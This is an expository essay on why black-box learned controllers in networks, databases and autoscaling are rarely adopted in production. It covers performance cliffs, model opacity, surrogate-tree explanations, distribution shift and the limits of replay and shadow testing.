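# Why black-box machine learning is hard to adopt in production infrastructure: untested scenarios and performance cliffs

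## What learned controllers do in infrastructure, and the argument against adopting them

Production infrastructure is the networks, data centres, databases and operating systems that run online services for real customers. Much of it relies on controllers, the parts of a system that repeatedly observe conditions and choose an action, such as setting a sending rate or assigning a job to a server, often many times a second and with no person involved. Most controllers in use today follow heuristics, which are hand-written rules that work well enough but don't guarantee the best result.

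Researchers have spent more than a decade building replacements that learn their decision rules from data or from trial and error, usually with a neural network. These learned controllers often win on published benchmarks, but operators, the companies and engineers who run the infrastructure, have adopted few of them. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes one large branch of this work as still not in production at scale despite sustained research. A common explanation is that the models are black boxes: people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the reasons for a decision, so they cannot tell when the decisions will turn bad.

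### Three decisions

Congestion control is the choice of how fast a computer sends data. Sending too fast makes queues along the path to the receiver overflow, and sending too slowly wastes capacity. The computer can't directly measure how much the path can carry, so it infers this from the acknowledgements that come back, how late they are and how many packets go missing. BBR is a widely deployed hand-written controller, and Sage is a learned one, a neural network that takes in 69 measurements. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes a hypothetical operator who wants to replace BBR with Sage because Sage has higher average throughput and shorter delays.

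A database query specifies which records the user wants but not how to find them. The query optimiser decides, for example, which table to read first and how to match the rows of one table with those of another. It generates alternative plans, estimates how much work each would take and picks the one that should take the least. Its estimates are often badly wrong, partly because they assume that queries run one at a time and that the conditions in a query are independent of each other. Tian (2025), in *Query Optimization in the Wild*, reports from Microsoft that industry has therefore shifted from seeking the best plan to avoiding really bad ones. The optimiser of SCOPE, an internal Microsoft data engine, forbids plans that pair every row of one table with every row of another, because a runaway job can consume excessive resources.

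Autoscaling is the choice of how many copies of a service to run. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running services across many machines, comes with a rule for this that fits on one line. The documentation page, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, gives it as:

desired copies = current copies × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up

The controller applies the rule every 15 seconds by default. With four copies, a target of 60% processor use and a measurement of 90%, the rule gives six copies. If the ratio of measured to target use is within 10% of 1, the controller changes nothing. When removing copies, it uses the highest number the rule produced in the last five minutes, so that a brief lull does not shut down capacity the service will need a minute later. If measurements are missing, it fills in values that make the change smaller.

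*VERA* (2026), which proposes a learned alternative, criticizes rules of this kind because they act only after load has crossed a limit, and because somebody who knows the application has to tune that limit by hand. But an engineer can work out on paper what the rules will do, without running an experiment. Under its default settings, for example, Kubernetes will at most double the number of copies or add four, whichever is more, in any 15 seconds.

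### Learning from examples and learning by trial

In supervised learning, engineers collect examples together with the right answer for each, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers are as close as possible to the right ones on average. The method suits prediction, such as estimating the next hour's traffic from the past week's. A separate step then turns the forecast into an action. François, Clemm and colleagues (2026), in *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management*, point out that the usual error measures treat a forecast that is too high and one that is too low as equally bad, even though too much capacity wastes the operator's money and too little interrupts the service. François and colleagues would rather have models forecast the capacity needed than the traffic, and train them with a measure that penalises shortages and excesses differently.

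Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of correct decisions, which nobody has for many control problems. Whether adding a server at noon was wise, for example, depends on later traffic and later decisions. The learning program tries actions, often in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward over time. It maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones. This total is also an average over the conditions that occurred in training. A disaster that occurs once in ten thousand training runs therefore barely changes it, unless the designers attach an enormous penalty, and one that never occurs in training has no effect on it.

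Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KIS-S*, used reinforcement learning to build an autoscaler called KIScaler, for services that run AI models on graphics processors (GPUs). Where the Kubernetes rule needs a single ratio, KIScaler takes in ten numbers. Among them are the current number of copies, processor and memory use, the rate of requests, the delay that 95% of requests stay under, and the direction in which delay and request rate are moving. A neural network with about 137,000 adjustable parameters turns these into an action: add or remove up to two copies on GPUs, do the same on ordinary processors, and prefer one kind of hardware or the other. During training the score after each step was:

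reward = −α × delay + β × GPU use − γ × surplus copies

The designers choose the weights α, β and γ, which set the trade-off between delay and hardware. Because the inputs include trends, such a controller can in principle add capacity before load crosses any threshold, which the Kubernetes rule cannot do.

Training ran for 100 episodes of 300 seconds, a little over eight hours of traffic. Zhang and colleagues report delays up to 6.7 times shorter than with a fixed set of copies running on CPUs alone. They ran every test on one machine with one GPU, under the same four artificial traffic patterns used in training. One of the controller's ten inputs is a label for the current pattern, which a live service would not supply. An engineer who wants to know how the 137,000-parameter controller will behave under a fifth pattern has little choice but to run the system.

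### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose a controller delivers 10% more throughput than its rival in 99 hours out of 100, and 94% less in the remaining hour. Its average throughput is still about 9% higher. The split of hours is invented, but the 94% comes from an experiment by Hè and colleagues. They found a scenario, a sequence of conditions over time, in which a fast link occasionally lost packets. BBR kept the link nearly full, while Sage overreacted to the losses, cut its rate sharply and ended with 94% less throughput. Operators generally do not know how often their own network produces such conditions.

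BBR's result matters to the interpretation, because it rules out the excuse that the network was simply bad. Hè and colleagues build this into a measure called regret, the gap between what a controller achieved in a scenario and the best that was achievable in the same scenario. For a scenario *e*,

R(e) = J\*(e) − J(e)

where J(e) is the total reward that the controller can expect and J\*(e) is the total for the best available alternative under identical conditions. An outage that defeats every controller produces little regret, while Sage's collapse produces a great deal. Before deploying a learned controller, they argue, an operator needs to know whether realistic scenarios with high regret exist, how much performance they would cost, and whether anything can contain the damage while the system runs. Average scores on a benchmark answer none of this.

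Database researchers met the same problem early. *Bao* (2020), a paper on steering a database's existing optimiser with a learned model, uses the term *tail catastrophe* for earlier systems that beat traditional optimisers on average but ran some queries as much as 100 times slower. *RELOAD* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compared a reinforcement-learning optimiser named Balsa with the standard optimiser of PostgreSQL, a popular open-source database. Balsa failed to beat PostgreSQL on 15 of the 26 test queries (57.7%). Near-ties count as failures, so the figure is evidence of unevenness more than of disaster. Still, a better total across the whole workload doesn't help a customer who runs one of the slower queries every morning.

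### The argument in six steps

The case against adoption, in its usual form, runs as follows.

1. The model is a black box. Engineers cannot read its decision rule and work out what it will do.
2. Tests cover only some of the scenarios that production will bring.
3. In the remaining scenarios the model may perform much worse than it did in the tests.
4. The drop may come abruptly, after only a small change in conditions. Such a drop is a performance cliff.
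5. A failure costs far more than the model gains on a typical day.
6. Therefore operators keep the rule they know.

Willinger, Gupta and colleagues made this argument early and bluntly for computer networks in *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (2023), where "NetAI" means AI applied to network problems. They wrote that black-box models force operators to "blindly trust" something without understanding how it works or when it does not. They also criticised the standard way of testing models, in which researchers set aside a random part of the data for testing and train on the rest. The test data then cover the same conditions as the training data, in about the same proportions, so a high score is weak evidence of generalisation, which is performance on conditions the model did not train on. Poor generalisation hardly matters in a spam filter, because a few wrong decisions do no great harm and engineers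 can fix them in the next version. In a network, a wrong decision can cause lost revenue, cancelled contracts or the shutdown of a service on which a business depends.

Willinger and colleagues have less evidence about what operators think. They treat reluctance to deploy as a sign of distrust, but it can have other causes. *Operationalizing AI/ML in Future Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts more weight on messy data, the work of fitting a model into existing systems and the cost of maintaining it afterwards.

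In the companion paper, *A NetAI Manifesto (Part II)*, Willinger, Gupta and colleagues connect the argument with Doyle's catch, an older engineering warning that modern simulation tools make it easy to demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently idealised conditions, which seldom hold in practice. They also describe two opposite mistakes by operators. Over-trust means giving a system freedom in situations beyond its abilities, and under-reliance means holding back a system that could have done the job. Keeping the old rule may well be under-reliance, but an operator cannot tell without a way to judge the model.

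*Tackling Deployability Challenges in ML-Powered Networks*, a short workshop paper by Rotman from the same year, supports the worry about unfamiliar conditions with an experiment on Pensieve, a learned controller that picks the picture quality for streaming video. After training on network data from Belgium, Pensieve did worse than a simple hand-written rule on every other data set in the comparison, and on data from Norway it did worse than picking at random. Rotman also argues that engineers can trace why a hand-written rule failed and adjust its logic, but struggle to do either with a neural network.

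The draft by François and colleagues carries more institutional weight because it states the consensus of the network management research group in the Internet Research Task Force, the sister organisation of the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards. The group has sent the draft to the RFC Editor, which publishes both bodies' documents, as an informational document, not a standard. François and colleagues observe that most AI proposals for running networks remain prototypes or simulations, while operators rely on procedures with predefined control loops and scenarios. Established algorithms come with clear guarantees and known troubleshooting methods, whereas a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters offers no comparable guarantee and is very hard to debug.

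The draft also gives accountability as a reason for operators' reluctance. The US communications regulator may fine an operator when emergency calls fail, and investigators will want to know what the systems did and why. Commercial products already use learned classifiers to sort network traffic, for instance to detect attacks, but operators have mostly declined to let models run the network.

The same reasons come up outside networking. Tian attributes industry's hesitation over learned query optimisers to several causes, including explainability, debugging, the risk of slower queries when workloads change, and the cost of training and running the optimisers. Gohil, who had interned at Google Cloud, writes in *Landscape of Debuggability in Machine Learning for Systems* that very few systems with learned components reach production, and that a major obstacle is the difficulty of debugging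 a model that goes wrong. This is an insider's impression, based partly on conversations with friends at other large cloud companies.

Nobody tests a hand-written rule in every scenario either, but an engineer can read the rule to predict what it will do in the untested ones. The Kubernetes formula allows this for a load that no test included, whereas KIScaler's parameters do not. Abruptness matters because an operator would have time to notice a gradual decline in performance and switch back.

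The argument against adoption rests on a lack of assurance and does not require proof that the model will fail. That makes it hard to refute, but its weak point is that hand-written rules may fail too. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) refers to deployed heuristics with severe performance problems under practical workloads, and observes that operators often run heuristics anyway because they are faster or more efficient than computing the best answer. The argument therefore also depends on a claim that its defenders often leave unstated, that the learned controller would fail worse, or less predictably, than the rule it replaces. Khilji and colleagues regard that comparison as unresolved.

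### A break-even calculation

Some invented numbers show what the premise about costs implies. Suppose a learned controller saves $20,000 a day in hardware and power, and a failure costs $5 million in refunds and lost business. Let *p* be the chance, on any given day, of a failure that the old rule would have avoided. The model pays for itself only if

p × $5,000,000 < $20,000, that is, p < 0.004

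or 0.4% a day. One failure wipes out the savings of 250 good days.

An operator might have to choose between two models that look the same from the outside. After expected losses, one fails on 0.1% of days and saves an average of $15,000 a day, while the other fails on 1% of days and loses an average of $30,000 a day. The operator tries each for 30 days. The first model has a 97% chance of finishing the trial without a failure, and the second has a 74% chance. If neither fails, both trials show an average saving of $20,000 a day, and the operator has almost no evidence about which model to keep.

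Settling the matter requires an upper bound on *p* that puts failures below 0.4% a day. A trial alone can supply that bound only if it is very long (about 750 days without a failure for 95% confidence, if the days are independent and alike). The threshold is the daily gain divided by the cost of a failure. If a failure cost $50,000 instead of $5 million, the same model would still yield a net gain even if it failed on more than a third of all days. The argument is therefore strongest where a single bad decision can bring down a whole service, and weaker where engineers can cap the loss from one bad decision.

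## What operators cannot do with a model they cannot read

Establishing the failure bound in the break-even calculation takes a trial of about two years. Operators who can read the model's decision rule can get some assurance much sooner. How much they lose when they cannot read a model depends on what opacity means and which of their tasks require reading it.

### What makes a model opaque

A model is opaque to a person who, even with full access to its code and parameters, cannot work out in a reasonable time why it produced one output and not another. The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who in 2004 described computer simulations as epistemically opaque when people cannot directly inspect and verify most of their steps. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) traces how the idea was extended to neural networks. An engineer can print all 137,000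 parameters of KIScaler, the learned autoscaler, and check any single multiplication, but cannot follow the combined effect of all the parameters.

A model can also be unreadable because it is secret. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps it confidential, so outsiders cannot examine it, although its documentation suggests that the calculation is simple enough to follow. Disclosure would solve that problem but would do little to make a neural network readable. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure for training a neural network is well understood, and that students often program it in a first course. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, add that even designers who know the procedure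 and have full access often cannot explain why training arrived at the parameters it did.

Complexity is the usual cause of opacity, but a complex system can still be readable. An engineer can search a list of 10,000 firewall rules for the one that blocked a packet. Opacity is also separate from randomness. A load balancer that picks servers at random is easy to understand even though its choices are unpredictable, while a trained network with no random step may be opaque even though it always gives the same answer for the same input.

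### Two meanings of interpretability

The chapter *Interpretability* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning gives two common definitions of interpretability: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result.

The load balancer that picks servers at random meets the first definition but not the second. The reverse case would be a job scheduler whose internals are hidden and that has always run the shortest waiting job. After watching a few thousand decisions, an operator can predict the next one without knowing whether the scheduler compares job length or something that usually tracks it, such as requested memory. If it compares memory, the predictions will fail when short jobs request a lot of it.

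*Demystifying Deep Learning in Networking*, by Zheng, Liu and colleagues, shows how an operator can go wrong by guessing a model's rule from its outputs. Given jobs of lengths 5, 1, 3 and 10, a learned scheduler picks the job of length 1. Given 9, 2, 7 and 15, it picks the job of length 2. The operator concludes that it runs the shortest job first. But given 20, 11, 13 and 14, it runs nothing and waits. Waiting may be sensible, since it keeps machines free for short jobs that could arrive soon, or it may be a mistake, and the operator cannot tell which from the outputs.

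### Predicting a decision

Databases offer a cleaner test because some predictions about them follow from logic alone. For example, narrowing a query's conditions cannot increase the number of matching rows. A query optimiser needs an estimate of that number to choose a plan. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (Wang, Qu et al., 2021) compared five learned estimators with nine traditional ones on four real data sets. The learned estimators were more accurate as long as the data did not change, but some of their estimates were illogical. When Wang and colleagues narrowed a condition from the range 320–800 to 340–740, the true number of matching rows fell, but the estimate from one learned model, LW-XGB, rose by 60.8%.

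Wang and colleagues then wrote down five rules that a user might expect any estimator to obey, and checked each model against them.

| Rule | Naru | MSCN | LW-XGB | LW-NN | DeepDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter condition never raises the estimate | broken | broken | broken | broken | kept |
| Estimates for the parts of a range add up to the estimate for the whole | broken | broken | broken | broken | kept |
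| The same query always gets the same estimate | broken | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| A query covering all the data gets 100% of the rows | kept | broken | broken | broken | kept |
| An impossible condition gets zero rows | kept | broken | broken | broken | kept |

DeepDB satisfied all five rules because it is built from histograms, or counts of how often values occur, and combines them only by adding and multiplying. Nothing in the design or training of MSCN, LW-XGB and LW-NN enforces the rules. Naru's inconsistency comes from random sampling. In 2,000 runs of one query with 1,036 matching rows, its estimates ranged from 0 to 5,992.

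These violations come from the raw models, and a simple check outside the model could catch some of them, such as a nonzero estimate for an impossible condition. An estimator that obeys the rules can still be inaccurate. In one test with changing data, DeepDB's large errors were about 100 times those of a conventional database system.

The study is now history as a description of the best models, but the problem has outlived it. Yi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *MonoM*, found that MSCN still broke the first rule and tried to train the fault away. They generated pairs of queries that differ only in the width of one range, so that the correct order of the two estimates is known in advance, and trained the network to minimise

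average estimation error + λ × average ordering error

The ordering error is close to 0 for a pair in the right order and close to 1 for a pair in the wrong order, and the weight λ sets how much order matters relative to accuracy. On a test set with about 90,000 pairs, the retrained models kept the right order more often and were no less accurate. But the penalty only makes violations rarer, so a database user who adds a filter still cannot count on a lower estimate for that query.

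### Tracing a fault and explaining an upgrade

Suppose an estimator predicts that a query will match ten rows, but it matches a million. With a traditional estimator, the engineer would immediately suspect the assumption that columns are independent, and check whether the query filters on two related columns, such as city and postcode. Wang and colleagues point out that with a neural network, it is difficult to tell whether a large error is an ordinary bad guess or comes from a bug in the code or the training data.

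Some bugs cause no obvious failure. Before training, engineers have to choose settings such as the size of the network, and they usually let a program try many combinations. If a bug makes that program pick a poor combination, training still produces a working model, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may pass every test case. Tests check whether the model's error is acceptable, or lower than the old estimator's. They can't check whether the error is as low as it would have been without the bug, because nobody knows that value.

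Developers also need to reproduce faults that customers report. Naru makes this hard because its randomness means it may give a different answer when the same query is run again. Recording the random numbers would remove most of this difficulty, but it wouldn't make the network any more readable.

An unreadable model also makes the effects of an upgrade harder to predict. If Kubernetes narrowed its tolerance from 10% to 5%, an engineer could tell customers that the change would affect those whose load hovers between 5% and 10% away from the target. A database vendor that replaces a neural estimator with a more accurate one cannot work out in the same way which queries will run slower. It is well worth running a log of past queries through both versions and listing the differences, but the list covers only the queries in the log.

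### Repairing one error without causing others

An engineer can add an exception for a failing case to a short hand-written rule and see from the text which other cases the exception affects. This gets harder as exceptions accumulate and interact. A neural network uses the same parameters for many different inputs, so retraining it on a failing case can change its answers on other inputs and may harm performance in normal conditions.

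In *SWatcher+*, Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sits between a learned estimator and the database and corrects the estimates without changing the model. It does not depend on how the estimator works. The database counts rows as it runs a query, and the system compares those counts with the estimates. It tracks the errors that would change the choice of plan and applies corrections to later queries. It requests retraining only when too many such errors accumulate. Liu and colleagues note that retraining does not guarantee better estimates where accuracy matters. With MSCN as the estimator, their system took between 44.3% and 101.4% of the running time of periodic retraining and was faster on 14 of 16 query types, even though they gave periodic retraining the best interval in hindsight.

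An operator can therefore repair some errors in a model that nobody understands, but only if the right answer becomes known soon afterwards. A database produces that answer during normal operation, but when a congestion controller chooses one sending rate, there is no way to observe what another rate would have achieved.

Liu and colleagues also found that correcting only some of the estimates can make plans worse, presumably because errors that used to cancel out no longer do. The same could happen with a readable estimator, so opacity does not explain every repair that makes plans worse.

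### Reading an imitation instead

If engineers cannot read a model, they can train a readable one, called a surrogate, to imitate it, and read that instead. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that produces such trees.

1. Feed the training inputs to the black box and record its answers. The tree will learn these answers, right or wrong.
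2. Draw a random share of the inputs, for example 30%. Grow a tree on one part of this share and test it on the rest.
3. Find the test inputs on which tree and black box disagree, and add them to the pool again with the black box's answers, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest agreement with the black box.
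5. Cut this tree down to the branches that handle the most inputs, for example the top ten.
6. Repeat the whole procedure, for example ten times, and output the tree that agrees best with the others. This guards against a freak result: in one experiment a few trees agreed with the rest on only about 80% of decisions.

One model they examined was a neural network that distinguishes traffic in a VPN, an encrypted private connection, from other traffic. Its designers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. A decision tree with three questions reproduced all of its decisions on the test data, and the questions concerned bytes 43, 47 and 49 of each recording, which have nothing to do with encryption. The recordings of ordinary traffic all began with a header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the bytes that followed were in different positions. Byte 49 held a protocol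 number in most VPN recordings and part of a machine's hardware address in the others. The network was sorting recordings by how they had been stored, which researchers call a shortcut because it gives the right answers on the available data without solving the task.

Another model detected every Heartbleed attack in the test data. Heartbleed makes a server leak the contents of its memory. The tree showed that the model relied on the size of the server's largest packet, and when Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, the total waiting time between packets worked almost as well. Both numbers were unusually high because the attacker in the data set had never closed a connection between messages. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after the server's reply, and the model detected none of them.

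These two models only classify traffic, but the seven cases also included Pensieve, a learned controller for streaming video, where the tree pointed to a possible weakness on unfamiliar inputs. In *Enabling Self-Driving Networks with Machine Learning*, Jacobs, Ferreira and Granville conclude from the seven cases that operators are right not to trust such models. That conclusion goes further than the sample allows, because Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues could examine only models with public code and data, which they say are in no way representative of the field.

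Shortcuts are also easier to find than to remove. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) used Trustee to show that its models relied on a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. The researchers collected new data without this shortcut, but the retrained models relied on another, the amount of data that the responding computer first offered to accept. After a further round of data collection, the trees showed no obvious shortcuts, though the researchers could not guarantee that no other bias remained. For the same reason, security practitioners hesitate to deploy intrusion detectors based on deep learning. Kumar and Thing (2024) applied Trustee and other explanation tools to such detectors.

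### What the imitation leaves out

The VPN case also showed a limit of surrogates, because the tree predicted every decision the network made in the original test without identifying what the network needed to make them. Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes in the VPN recordings so that the tree would classify all of them as ordinary traffic. The network's accuracy did not change, because it had other shortcuts among the 784 bytes it received. Its accuracy fell to little better than a coin flip only when they scrambled the first 128 bytes.

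*How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can mislead even when it agrees with the black box on every decision. For instance, the model may use a forbidden input, while the explanation reaches the same answers through permitted inputs that are correlated with the forbidden one.

Rare cases are the greater worry for infrastructure. Trustee's full tree for the Heartbleed detector had 899 nodes, too many to interpret, so Jacobs and colleagues cut it to the three most used branches. They argue that the rarely used branches mostly reflect quirks of the training data. Cutting them is reasonable for finding a shortcut that drives most decisions, but a controller may rely on a rarely used branch during an overload. A tree that agrees with a controller on 99% of a million decisions disagrees on 10,000, and all of those could occur during a single overload.

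Jacobs and colleagues accept that a surrogate tree can prove that a model does not deserve trust, by revealing a shortcut, but cannot prove that a model is trustworthy. An operator can therefore use the tree to reject a model but should not use it to approve one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) goes further and argues that people should use models they can read from the start whenever the stakes are high. Jacobs and colleagues consider this generally impractical for network problems because the patterns in the data are too intricate.

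### Trusting a record

People rely on many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still debate how they work. Doboszewski and Elder draw on computational reliabilism to defend this kind of trust in opaque algorithms in astronomy. On this view, people may justifiably believe an algorithm's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can explain how it produces them.

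They attach the conditions that the training data should span a wide range of realistic possibilities, and that researchers should track the biases their choices introduce and first try the algorithm where other methods can check its answers. A model from cosmology shows why the data must be varied. It estimated the density of matter in simulated universes to within 10% from a single galaxy, but failed on galaxies from a different simulation program. The VPN detector also failed to meet the condition on training data, although its record had been nearly flawless.

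Opacity alone is not enough reason to reject a model. The case for trusting a learned row estimator's track record is fairly good, because the database checks the estimates as it runs queries and quickly builds up a large record. The case is much weaker for a controller whose worst conditions come once a year. Working most of the time is also a low standard where one failure cancels the savings of 250 good days.

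A model also differs from an anaesthetic in that operators retrain it as traffic changes, whereas the drug stays the same from one patient to the next. Stein and Raidl argue that training is sensitive to both its random starting values and the data, so small initial differences can produce a markedly different network. The new model may behave much like the old one, but the operator has to test it to confirm that. An operator who retrains every week never has more than a week's record of how the current model behaves in service.

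## Why testing leaves some behaviour unknown

An operator who cannot read a controller has to judge it by its results in tests. A test result is usually an average. If p(c) is the share of condition *c* in the test data and L(c) is the model's loss (its error, or its shortfall in performance) under that condition, then

test loss = Σ p(c) × L(c)

In service the same conditions occur in other proportions, q(c), and the operator gets

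loss in service = Σ q(c) × L(c)

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in service and those in the training data. The usual random split into training and test data, which Willinger and colleagues criticised, cannot reveal it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 1% in ordinary conditions and 50% in a rare condition that makes up 1% of the test data. The test loss is about 1.5%. If the rare condition later makes up 30% of cases in service, the loss rises to 15.7%, although the model has not changed. If the condition never occurred in the test, the model's loss in it is unknown, and more data from other conditions will not reveal it. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the established mathematical guarantees of generalisation hold only when the training and test distributions are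 the same.

How engineers split their data can therefore change the score a great deal. Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, studied a neural network that forecasts how fast a processor will execute instructions. They cut recordings of running programs into about 219,000 short windows. When they split these at random into training and test data, the mean error was 0.4%. However, neighbouring windows share four of their five readings, so a random split leaves near-copies of many test windows in the training data. When they held out one whole program at a time, the mean error rose to 0.9%, which is still small, but single errors reached about 26%.

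Meta made a similar mistake with LEAP, a model that predicts how fast an AI training job will run on each type of processor in its data centres. Askari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Look Before You Launch* that an early internal evaluation used jobs from the same period as the training data. It overstated accuracy by more than 20 percentage points compared with accuracy on later days.

### Where the shift comes from

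New hardware is one source of unknown behaviour. Askari and colleagues took a neural network that had matched the accuracy of Meta's production model, trained it without data from one hardware type, and tested it on that type. Across three hardware types tested this way, accuracy fell by an average of 37 points. Removing the same number of jobs at random reduced it by less than 2 points. The missing types' specifications, such as memory and computing speed, lay within the range of the others, so checking that every input was within its usual limits would not have detected the problem.

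Software changes too, sometimes in ways that look trivial. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that diagnoses faulty machines from test results and error messages. One platform update added a prefix to the name of the symptom "gpu-pcie-bus-error". An engineer would still recognise the symptom, but a model that had learned a separate code for each name would treat the new name as unknown. The Google system avoids this by using a language model to convert names into numbers, so that similar names get similar values.

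User load can change from one minute to the next. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) plots request rates for three services in a production cluster and shows smooth changes, sudden ones and some with no discernible pattern. Stored data also change. A learned index, a model that predicts where a database keeps a record, performs very well on data that never change. According to *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), inserting new records either forces resource-intensive retraining or makes the index perform worse.

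The least obvious source of untested conditions is the controller itself. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so a video player that chooses low picture quality, and therefore downloads small pieces, may measure a lower speed than the network could provide. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) found such an effect in data from Puffer, a research website that streams television and assigns viewers to controllers at random. Random assignment gave each controller the same mix of connections, yet the measured speeds differed between two of the controllers. Replacing a controller can thus change the inputs even if the network stays the same. A learned controller can also steer the system into states that were rare or absent in training, such as an almost empty video buffer.

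### How much a test can cover

Suppose a network can be in any of 20 conditions at each step, for example five levels of bandwidth combined with four levels of packet loss. A scenario of ten steps can then unfold in

20^10 ≈ 10^13

ways. For comparison, He and Liu (2026), in *ReForge*, built a simulator that plays 8,192 video sessions in 0.53 seconds. At that rate, running every ten-step scenario once would take about 21 years. Ten steps is also short. A video of a little over three minutes, cut into four-second pieces, requires 48 decisions, and the number of scenarios exceeds 10^62.

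These counts overstate the difficulty, because many scenarios are so alike that a controller performs about equally well in all of them. A modest sample is enough if performance varies smoothly between neighbouring scenarios, but not if it can drop sharply between two of them. Random sampling is also inefficient. Hè and colleagues observe that nearly all the tests go to scenarios that every controller handles well or to outages that none can handle.

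Operators do not need to test every scenario if all they want is a limit on how often the controller fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction *p* of days, independently from one day to the next. The chance of *n* days without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

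p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The break-even example required a failure rate below 0.4% a day, so the operator needed 3/0.004 = 750 days without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs almost 1,200 days.

Running the controller in 750 clusters for one day would shorten the trial, but the clusters would share that day's software release and perhaps the same holiday traffic, so their results wouldn't be independent. A simulator can produce 750 days of operation in an afternoon, but the bound then applies only to failures in the simulator. The rule also assumes that all the days are alike. Over two years, an operator will probably install new machines, update the software and gain or lose customers, so the first months of the trial will reflect conditions that no longer exist.

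### Replayed traffic and shadow mode

Engineers can make tests more realistic by recording production traffic and replaying it to the new controller. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes this as standard practice for bringing research on memory systems into production. Replay preserves combinations of conditions that engineers would not think to simulate, such as a burst of requests during a backup. It also lets them compare two controllers on the same recording. However, replay cannot test conditions that did not occur during the recording, and it usually assumes that the new controller would have faced the same conditions as the old one.

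Alomar and colleagues showed that this assumption can reverse a conclusion. They compared two hand-written rules for choosing picture quality, BBA and a version of BOLA1 whose settings they had adjusted. A replay simulator predicted that the adjusted BOLA1 would stall 1.34 times as much as BBA, but when they deployed it on Puffer, it stalled only 0.7 times as much. The simulator had treated recorded download speeds as a fixed property of the network, although they depended partly on the earlier controllers' choices. The researchers' method first estimates the underlying network conditions, then calculates what speed the new controller would have obtained. Its error in predicting stalls was at most 28%, compared with 49–68% for the replay simulator. However, it needs data from a randomised trial of several existing controllers, which many operators do not have. Because both rules were hand-written,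 the experiment also shows that replay can mislead engineers even about controllers whose rules they can read.

In shadow mode, engineers connect the new controller to live inputs and log its decisions while the old controller keeps running the system. This exposes missing inputs, crashes, slow responses and absurd decisions at almost no risk. It also tests the controller on current hardware and traffic, unlike an old recording. For a pure forecast, such as tomorrow's traffic, shadow mode is almost as good as a live test because engineers can compare the forecast with the actual traffic the next day.

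Shadow testing is much less informative when a controller's decisions affect what happens next. Suppose a shadow autoscaler recommends two more copies of a service and the live autoscaler adds none. The service remains overloaded, so the shadow autoscaler recommends two more at the next step. Engineers cannot tell from the log whether the first two would have been enough, or whether the shadow autoscaler would have gone on to add too many, because after the first disagreement its inputs come from a system run by the live autoscaler.

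Only a live trial includes the effects of the new controller's own decisions. In 2020 *Learning in situ* reported such a trial on the video-streaming service Puffer, with 63,508 users and 38.6 years of streamed video. Sophisticated and learned controllers had performed well in simulators and emulators, but in the trial they did not easily beat a simple rule based on how much video was in the buffer. The paper attributes this partly to extreme network and user behaviour. Such extremes also make live trials slow, because a few unusual sessions can dominate an average.

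### Two early experiments

The trial on Puffer prompted Rotman and colleagues to test how Pensieve, the learned video controller, performs when network conditions differ from those it was trained on. They used six data sets of network speeds: one from a 3G network in Norway, one from a 4G network in Belgium and four that they generated from probability distributions. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six. They scored each test on picture quality, with penalties for stalls and changes in quality. They compared Pensieve with a simple buffer-based rule and a program that picked the quality at random.

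Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule in all six cases where the training and test data came from the same set. In the 30 mismatched pairs, it usually lost to the rule and sometimes did worse than random choice. The experiment was harsh because each copy of Pensieve trained on a single data set, and in the four artificial sets the speed at one moment had no connection with the speed at the next, unlike on a real network. But the copy trained on Belgian data failed on Norwegian data, as described earlier, and both of those data sets were real.

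Rotman and colleagues proposed switching from Pensieve to the buffer-based rule when conditions look unfamiliar. They tested three warning signals: unusual recent network speeds, differences among the actions chosen by five copies of Pensieve, and differences among five estimates of future reward. Each signal improved the worst, mean and median scores over the mismatched pairs, but the mean score with the action signal was still below that of random choice. In familiar conditions, the switching systems scored between the rule and Pensieve alone because they sometimes switched unnecessarily.

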